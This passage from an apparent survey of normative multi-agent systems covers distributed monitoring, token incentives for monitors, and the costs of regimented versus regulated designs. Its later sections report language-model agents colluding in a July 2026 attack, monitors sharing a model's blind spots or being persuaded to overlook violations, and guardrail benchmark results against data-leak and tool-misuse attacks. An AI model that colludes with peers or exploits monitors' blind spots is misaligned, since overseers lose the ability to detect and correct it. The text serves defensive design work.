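In the first method, from Bauer and Falcone, the monitors pass on unanswered questions. The monitor at point 1 detects the car but has no information about the jam, so it sends out two questions: was there a jam at point 2 at that moment, and will the car leave at point 5 without having gone through point 3? The monitor at point 2 answers the first question and passes on the second. The monitors reach a verdict once no questions remain. Formally, the questions make up a logical formula that each monitor rewrites based on its observations. Every monitor must be able to communicate with every other.

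In the second method, which is Testerink's own, the monitors pass on their observations. Each monitor combines the observations it receives with its own, and detects the violation once the last relevant one has arrived. The monitors don't all need to be in direct contact, but messages must not be able to travel in a circle. The drawback is that if an observation needs up to four steps to cross the network, a verdict may come four steps late. This matters little for a fine sent by post, but the monitors could not use such a verdict to stop the car at point 5.

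Testerink proves that the second method produces no false accusations and finds every violation that a monitor could in principle detect while the system runs. Dividing the work therefore need not make monitoring less accurate, as long as the monitors' observations are correct and the necessary information reaches them.

### Why each agent leaves monitoring to the others

The authorities that own the monitors on a motorway can simply run them. Agents need a reason to monitor each other, because monitoring takes effort and mostly benefits others.

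Alechina and colleagues study this problem using a website where agents post content. Some posts violate a norm, for example by containing copyrighted images, and each violation that appears on the site causes damage. An agent gains 1 from posting and loses a smaller amount, α, from checking another agent's post.

Suppose that checking a post takes an effort α of 0.1, that a fifth of posts are bad, and that each bad post that appears causes a loss of 50, shared equally among the site's 1,000 agents. Checking a post prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, which is well worth the effort, even after counting the poster's loss when a bad post is discarded. But the agent that checks saves only its own share, 10 / 1,000 = 0.01, which is a tenth of its effort. Every agent is therefore better off leaving the checking to others, so no agent checks.

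The site could pay monitors out of fines, but in an open system a violator may leave without paying and return under a new identity. Alechina and colleagues instead use scrip, an internal currency that agents need in order to post and that has no other value. Their mechanism works as follows, where b is the proportion of bad posts.

1. An agent that wants to post pays one token to a randomly chosen agent that has not reached the maximum holding.
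2. It asks for a monitor. Every agent with fewer than k tokens volunteers, and a random draw selects one of them.
3. If the monitor finds nothing wrong, the post appears and the monitor receives nothing.
4. If the monitor finds a violation, the post does not appear, and a randomly chosen agent that has enough tokens pays the monitor 1/b tokens.

When a fifth of posts are bad, the reward for finding one is five tokens. A monitor therefore earns 0.2 × 5 = 1 token per check on average, which is the price of a post. Checking takes 0.1 in effort now and brings a gain of 1 later, so it is worthwhile if the agent is patient enough and might otherwise run out of tokens. Agents stop volunteering once they have k tokens because they then have no reason to earn more.

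The agents pay each other so that the number of tokens stays constant. If a central bank collected the fees and paid the rewards, ten checks that found no violations would remove ten tokens from circulation, while ten checks that found four violations would add a net ten. Agents often cannot afford to post when there are too few tokens, and nobody volunteers when there are too many.

Alechina and colleagues prove that, if the agents are numerous and patient enough, there is a threshold k at which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its strategy. Some agent then always volunteers and catches any violation, so no bad post appears. But the agents could also settle on a threshold of zero, where nobody volunteers and no agent would gain by being the only volunteer. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the system announce the better arrangement and ask the agents to follow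 it.

### Why intentional violations are harder

The mechanism above assumes that agents post bad content by accident, so monitors always have something to find. Alechina and colleagues prove that no stable arrangement can catch every violation if agents violate the norm on purpose. Suppose one did. Agents would have no reason to attempt a violation, since they would always be caught. But monitors earn nothing unless they find a violation, so they would stop checking and report that everything was fine. Agents would then start submitting bad posts again, because they could do so without being caught.

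The system can still keep the number of violations very small. Suppose a bad post is worth κ = 2 to the agent if it goes undetected, and a good post is worth 1. If the system checks half of all posts at random, a bad post is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, so the agent gains nothing by choosing it. In general, the system has to check a proportion 1 − 1/κ of the posts. It decides whether to check a post only after the agent has submitted it, because otherwise agents would submit bad posts whenever they knew there would be no check.

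The designer also chooses a tolerable proportion of bad submissions, β*. If this is 5 per cent, the reward for finding one is 1/0.05 = 20 tokens. The system adjusts the proportion of posts it checks to keep violations close to β*, using the formula 1 − β*/(βκ), where β is the current proportion of bad submissions.

| Bad submissions | Posts checked | Average value of a bad post to the agent | What agents prefer |
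| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 37.5% | 1.25 | Bad posts |
| 5% | 50% | 1 | Neither |
| 10% | 75% | 0.5 | Good posts |

When violations fall below the target, the system makes them more attractive. Alechina and colleagues call this perverse, but the monitors would stop monitoring if there were no violations to find. At the target, monitors catch half of the bad submissions, and the other half, 2.5 per cent of all submissions, appear on the site.

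The designer can set the target violation rate as low as they like, but monitors' rewards then become rarer and larger. At 0.1 per cent, a monitor would have to check a thousand posts on average to find one violation, for which it would receive a thousand tokens. It might be better to plant harmless test violations that monitors can't distinguish from real ones. Monitors would then have a reason to check even if no agent ever broke the norm. Planted violations fall outside Alechina and colleagues' model, in which every bad post comes from an agent that wants to publish it.

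### What the simulations tested

The proofs apply to sufficiently large systems, so Alechina and colleagues ran simulations to see how large a system has to be. In the runs they report, a fifth of posts were bad by accident, there were two tokens per agent, and agents volunteered when they had fewer than five tokens. They measured how much the distribution of tokens differed from the theory's prediction, because this distribution determines how many agents volunteer.

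With 1,000 agents, the token distribution stayed very close to the prediction for a million rounds. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times as great, which Alechina and colleagues think may still be tolerable. When the system started with a very unequal distribution, with every agent holding either no tokens or nine, it approached the predicted distribution within about five rounds per agent.

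In another version, five agents each paid one token towards a reward, so no agent lost five at once. The distribution was again stable, but it differed from the original by more than expected, and more agents had no tokens. The suggested remedy is to add tokens.

Alechina and colleagues programmed the simulated agents to follow the threshold rule. The results therefore show that tokens keep circulating among agents that follow the rule, but not that real agents would choose to follow it. The claim that they would depends on the proofs, which assume that agents want to post and weigh their gains against their efforts.

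New agents start without tokens, so they gain nothing by leaving and returning under another name. The random choice of monitors and payers is meant to make collusion unprofitable. Agents that only want to cause damage are harder to deal with, because they don't respond to incentives. If all agents keep track of the token balances and the system stops whenever they disagree, one such agent can stop it. Standard protocols for reaching agreement can prevent this if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or with any number of malicious agents if the agents can use cryptographic signatures.

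The mechanism also covers only prohibitions on single actions, and it works best when the system can delay an action until somebody has checked it. It assumes that a monitor can prove a violation with evidence others can verify almost instantly, which rules out false accusations. A medic's failure to rescue a fan meets none of these conditions, because there is no action to delay and other agents may disagree about whether the medic could have done more.

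### When the monitors are language models

Agents built on language models may not respond to tokens as Alechina and colleagues assume. They may prioritise finishing their own tasks, or give in to pressure from the agents they are supposed to monitor.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence that language-model agents can collude, and that an agent can recognise a violation without preventing it, but it does not show how often agents report one another. At least one agent stayed out of the attack. That is better than joining, but it protects nobody unless the agent also alerts someone who can intervene. OpenAI had not set the agents up to monitor their peers, so they might have behaved differently with clear instructions to report violations and an easy way to do so.

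Distributed monitoring is most useful when monitors fail independently. If all the agents run the same model, an argument that persuades one of them to overlook a violation may persuade the rest. Almost all the monitors could then become unreliable at once, and a protocol that tolerates up to a third of them being unreliable would give little protection. Adding more copies of the model would not help much.

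A central monitor built on the same model as the agents has some advantages over agents monitoring each other. It has no task of its own to finish, and the designer can keep it out of the agents' conversations, although it may still read their arguments in the transcripts it checks. But it is likely to share their blind spots. If training has taught the model that a certain kind of cheating is an acceptable way to solve a problem, the monitor may approve when an agent does it. Since it alone judges every case, no other monitor would catch the mistake.

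A designer can reduce this risk by using a different model for the monitor and, where possible, simple programs that check logs against fixed rules. Different models may still share some weaknesses, because their developers often use similar data and methods. The designer could also use planted violations to test whether a second model catches what the first one misses.

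## What does each design cost?

Jensen and colleagues rank their four designs by complexity alone, but the designs have other costs. Specifying and programming the organisation takes effort, and running it takes computing power, time and money. The agents may lose autonomy. The organisation may also fail to achieve some objectives, which hurts the people it is supposed to serve. Reducing one of these costs can increase another. For example, software that stops medics from entering a fight is fairly easy to write and needs few resources to run, but it also keeps them from reaching injured fans in the middle of the fight.

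### Removing an option, pricing it and refusing entry

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes a system by the paths it can take from one state to another. Regimentation makes some paths impossible, which reduces the agents' autonomy. Sanctions leave every path open but take resources from agents that follow the wrong ones.

This difference matters most when the norm is a bad one. In one of their examples, a designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on a 10 km road, but has set a speed limit of 15 km/h with a €10,000 fine. A car that obeys the limit needs 40 minutes. If the designer regiments the limit, no car can meet the objective. If the designer only fines speeding, a car can still meet it by breaking the limit, though few owners would pay €10,000 to save a few minutes. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest raising the limit to 20 km/h, which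 would cut the trip to 30 minutes, or applying the original limit only in heavy traffic. Cutting the fine to €5 would have a similar effect, because more cars would break the limit. A larger sanction therefore takes away more autonomy, and a fine that nobody can afford is close to regimentation.

In *Designing Minimal Effective Normative Systems with the Help of Lightweight Formal Methods*, Hao, Kang and colleagues want a set of norms to be minimal as well as effective, so that it does not constrain agents unnecessarily.

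Screening agents at entry affects autonomy differently. An agent that passes keeps all its options without penalty, while one that fails loses them all, including those the organisation would have welcomed. Suppose a medic would rescue nine fans out of ten but refuse to rescue the one in the middle of the fight. A regulated design lets it rescue the nine and penalises it for the refusal. A gatekeeper that admits only fully willing medics would turn it away, and the organisation would lose nine rescues unless a better medic applied.

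### Is the ordering by complexity right?

Jensen and colleagues claim that middleware is simpler than organisation-aware agents, and that restricted designs are simpler than regulated ones. The table lists the parts each design needs.

| Part | Restricted-middleware | Restricted-agent | Regulated-middleware | Regulated-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisational reasoning | In the middleware | In every agent | In the middleware | In every agent |
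| Tracking completed objectives | The middleware observes or asks | Agents inform each other | The middleware observes or asks | Agents inform each other |
| A way for agents to report preferences | Useful, so that tasks go to willing agents | None | Useful, since agents may decline tasks | None |
| Check at entry | Desires and abilities | Desires and abilities | Abilities, if anything | Abilities, if anything |
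| Monitoring and sanctioning | None | None | In the middleware | Among the agents |
| Weighing sanctions against desires | None | None | In every agent, if sanctions are to deter | In every agent |

Moving the organisational reasoning into middleware may not reduce the programming work much. The rules are similar either way, and a designer who builds all the agents can write the rules once and copy them into each agent. Middleware saves more work in an open system, where each builder would otherwise have to write or install the rules.

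Middleware also needs extra parts when agents don't understand the organisation. For example, if two medics are searching for the injured, the middleware has to tell each of them whom to inform, or coordinate the search itself.

The bigger problem is that middleware has no access to the agents' preferences. To avoid assigning rescues to unwilling medics, the designer has to let agents report their preferences and add a procedure for reassigning tasks. The more the agents report, the more reasoning the middleware has to do for each of them, so this design is clearly simpler only if it ignores their preferences.

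Restricted designs need no monitor or sanctions, but some of the work moves to checking agents before they join. If one party builds all the agents, this may amount to ordinary testing. In an open system, a good entry check may be harder to build than a monitor, because it has to predict whether an unfamiliar program will put the rescue first, while a monitor only has to establish whether the fan was in the ambulance within twenty minutes.

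Regulated designs also involve work that the table does not show. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) studies where to place monitors on a limited budget when each has a price and can observe only part of the system. *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that do not know in advance how closely they are monitored. Unlike agents in a restricted design, they have to learn this while also learning what their actions lead to.

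The 2013 ordering is therefore most plausible when one party builds all the agents and their preferences hardly matter. In an open system, a restricted design is simpler mainly if the designer skips the entry check, but then nothing supports the assumption that agents want their objectives.

### How hard is it to find norms that work?

The designer of a regulated system also has to find norms and sanctions that lead self-interested agents to behave acceptably. *Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) analyses how much computation this takes. It extends their earlier paper, *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, which sets out the basic model.

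In this model, a norm set contains rules that define violations, for example that parking without paying counts as a parking violation, and rules that attach sanctions to them, such as a fine of €50. The designer specifies which preferences the agents might have and which behaviour is acceptable in each case. The norm set works if every Nash equilibrium leads to acceptable behaviour. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

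In a small example, two agents each show heads or tails. Under one set of preferences, each earns 1 if their sides differ and nothing if they match, but the designer wants them to match. Without norms, the equilibria are the two mismatches. Bulling and Dastani's norm set makes the mismatches unavailable, so the equilibria become the outcomes where both agents show heads or both show tails.

This example has only four combinations to check, but the number grows quickly. If ten agents each choose between two actions in each of ten states, each agent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, and together they have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

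Bulling and Dastani prove that a better method is unlikely to avoid this difficulty in general. They place the problems they study in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in the question.

| The designer's question | Its logical form | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this norm set work? | For every combination of strategies with an unacceptable outcome, there is an agent that would gain by changing its strategy | Complete for the second level (Π₂ᴾ) |
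| Does any norm set work? | There is a norm set such that, for every combination with an unacceptable outcome, there is an agent that would gain by changing its strategy | Complete for the third level (Σ₃ᴾ) |

"Complete" means that these problems are as hard as any at that level. Even checking a proposed norm set is hard, whereas for many hard problems, such as making a timetable, a proposed solution is easy to check. A designer can still check a small model exhaustively, or test norms in simulation and accept that agents may find a loophole. The results concern the worst case, so a particular system may be much easier to analyse.

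*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* studies a related but even harder computational problem, finding restrictions that create at least one equilibrium with the desired behaviour. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time to solve it can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the problem's size. That is about 4 billion when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. The paper also distinguishes restrictions that cost something once from those that cost something every time they apply. A designer needs to know which kind a norm is, because recurring costs can become large even if the norm costs little to introduce.

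Bulling and Dastani's method also requires the designer to list the preferences that agents might have. If an agent with other preferences enters, norms that passed the check may fail. So a designer who wants a guarantee has to make some assumptions about what agents want, even in a regulated design.

### Can enforcement pay for itself?

*Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, 2014) simulates a system in which fines fund enforcement. Agents travel through lanes made up of cells, entering and leaving through gateways. They move one cell at a time, and each move has a 1 per cent chance of failing. An agent knows its own position but not the others', so agents can get in each other's way. To prevent this, each of the eight lanes has an obligatory direction of travel.

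The enforcement authority detects each violation with a fixed probability. The agents are selfish and know this probability. If the authority catches an agent travelling the wrong way, it turns the agent round and fines it. The paper gives the fine as 0.1 reward units in one place and 1.0 in another, but both are more than the 0.05 units it costs to impose the sanction. Monitoring costs rise exponentially with the probability of detection and the number of agents.

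Fagundes and colleagues varied the detection probability from 0.01 to 0.13 and ran each simulation for a million time steps. With ten agents, the authority made the largest profit at a detection probability of 0.03 and stopped making a profit at around 0.09.

The most profitable level is not necessarily the best one. Fines bring in money only when agents violate the norms, so an authority that deterred everyone would have no income. Fagundes and colleagues warn that selfish agents may cause so many coordination problems at 0.03 that the norms become ineffective. They recommend looking for a level that keeps these problems acceptable while enforcement still pays for itself. Their short paper does not report how many problems occurred at each level, so it shows what enforcement costs but not how much it reduces these problems.

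The exact figures also depend on the cost formulas that Fagundes and colleagues chose for this environment. If monitoring cost the same however many agents there were, as it might with fixed cameras, adding agents could make stricter enforcement profitable. In an open system, where violators can leave without paying, the tokens that Alechina and colleagues propose may be a better way to pay monitors than fines.

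### Overhead in language-model systems

For agents built on language models, simple checks take very little time compared with the models themselves. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for the control room of an electricity grid. Its governance checks took between 12 and 16 milliseconds per request with up to eight simultaneous users, about a hundredth of the time the language model took. The test included only requests that read information, so it does not show the overhead of supervising an agent that can change things.

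Judging actions with a language model takes longer than applying fixed checks. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the fixed checks take less than 10 milliseconds per run, while the model takes 1.2 seconds to judge an action. An average run contains two actions that need a decision, so judging both would add 2.4 seconds. The system calls the model for only 3.1 per cent of decisions, which reduces the average delay to 0.073 seconds.

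Low-overhead checks may not catch much, however. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) combine written charters for the agents' roles with a control plane, middleware that governs which agents may communicate and what they may send. They also place guardrails inside agents that allow it. They tested the system on six benchmarks in which attackers try to make agents leak data or misuse tools.

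| Checks in use, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed rules on routes, message formats and capabilities | 26.4% |
| Fixed rules, plus a model that checks messages against the charters | 22.0% |
| Guardrails inside the agents only | 7.8% |
| All of these | 4.8% |

This suggests that middleware may see too little of what agents do. Kachuee and colleagues note that if an agent can't be inspected, checks at its boundary may miss what it does internally and cannot undo the damage. But the benchmarks test resistance to attackers, and middleware might do better at detecting that an agent has neglected its role.

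Some of the other guardrails tested alongside MAS-Guard reduced attacks but also prevented agents from completing ordinary tasks. MAS-Guard kept task success within the range expected from unguarded agents. *AgentSys* reports an extreme case from an older model, GPT-4o-mini. With a rigid defence called CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 30 per cent of ordinary tasks.

Feedback can reduce this drawback. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that explaining to an agent why an action is unsafe helped it complete more ordinary tasks in fewer steps, while less than doubling the text it had to read. Kachuee and colleagues found that ToolSafe lowered task success in their tests, so the benefit may not carry over to other models and tasks.

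*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the agent plan before it acts. A program checks the plan against formal rules, and a monitor later blocks any action that would break them. After a block, the agent can consult the plan for another way to proceed. The table shows results for 50 airline customer-service tasks. AgentSpec is a monitor without such a plan.

| Agent model and guardrail | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Total violations | Cost per task |
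| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini, none | 48% | 34% | 29 | $0.031 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec | 60% | 50% | 8 | $0.032 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria | 60% | 60% | 0 | $0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, none | 64% | 52% | 11 | $0.318 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AgentSpec | 62% | 56% | 7 | $0.344 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria | 88% | 88% | 0 | $0.796 |

Soteria's extra cost comes mainly from planning, since it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. With GPT-5.4-mini, adding the monitor to a version whose plans were already checked reduced the cost per task from $0.149 to $0.125 and raised the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent.

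The results were less favourable on 43 longer tasks involving files and documents. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of them, but only 5 without a violation. With Soteria it completed 8, all without violations, at less than half the cost. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the violations matter. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and a user might be happy with a correct file that the agent never reread. He and colleagues count every task with a violation as a failure, which favours a system that blocks violations.

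Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. He et al. also corrected mistakes and added missing rules while auditing the results, so a first version is likely to be incomplete. Kachuee et al. had an AI coding agent write their charters, but they warn that developers still have to check and maintain the charters.

### An invented comparison

The following figures are invented to show how these drawbacks can affect the choice of design. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions. Deviating would do 50 units of good in each of 20 cases and 40 units of harm in each of 30 others. In the best outcome, agents make all the helpful deviations and none of the harmful ones. The table shows how far each policy falls short of this.

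| Policy | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 30 × 40 | 1,200 |
| Block every deviation | 20 × 50 | 1,000 |
| Monitor every action at 0.5 each, deter 80% of harmful deviations and excuse helpful ones | 1,000 × 0.5 + 6 × 40 | 740 |
| Screen agents for 200, let a share f of harmful deviations through and leave helpful ones free | 200 + 1,200f | 200 if f = 0; 1,400 if f = 1 |

The calculation treats blocking as free and assumes that the risk of being caught and sanctioned is enough to deter most violators. Monitoring is cheaper than blocking if it costs less than 0.76 per action. Screening is cheaper than monitoring if it lets through less than 45 per cent of harmful deviations, and cheaper than blocking if it lets through less than two thirds. Combining screening with monitoring is never the cheapest option here.

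Mistakes can also change the ranking. If agents do not trust the monitor to excuse them, they may abandon some helpful deviations. If they abandon more than 26 per cent, blocking every deviation costs less than monitoring. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring a similar loss in real systems, the false-deny rate, which is the share of actions the governance layer wrongly blocks.

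Screening, too, may exclude agents that would have deviated for good reasons. It costs 320 if it lets through 10 per cent of the harmful deviations, but it costs more than monitoring if it also prevents nine of the helpful ones.

The cost of screening also depends on how long agents stay. Suppose the 200 is the cost of screening 20 agents that take 50 actions each. If agents left after 10 actions, the organisation would have to screen 100 of them for the same work, which would cost 1,000. Even perfect screening would then cost more than monitoring.
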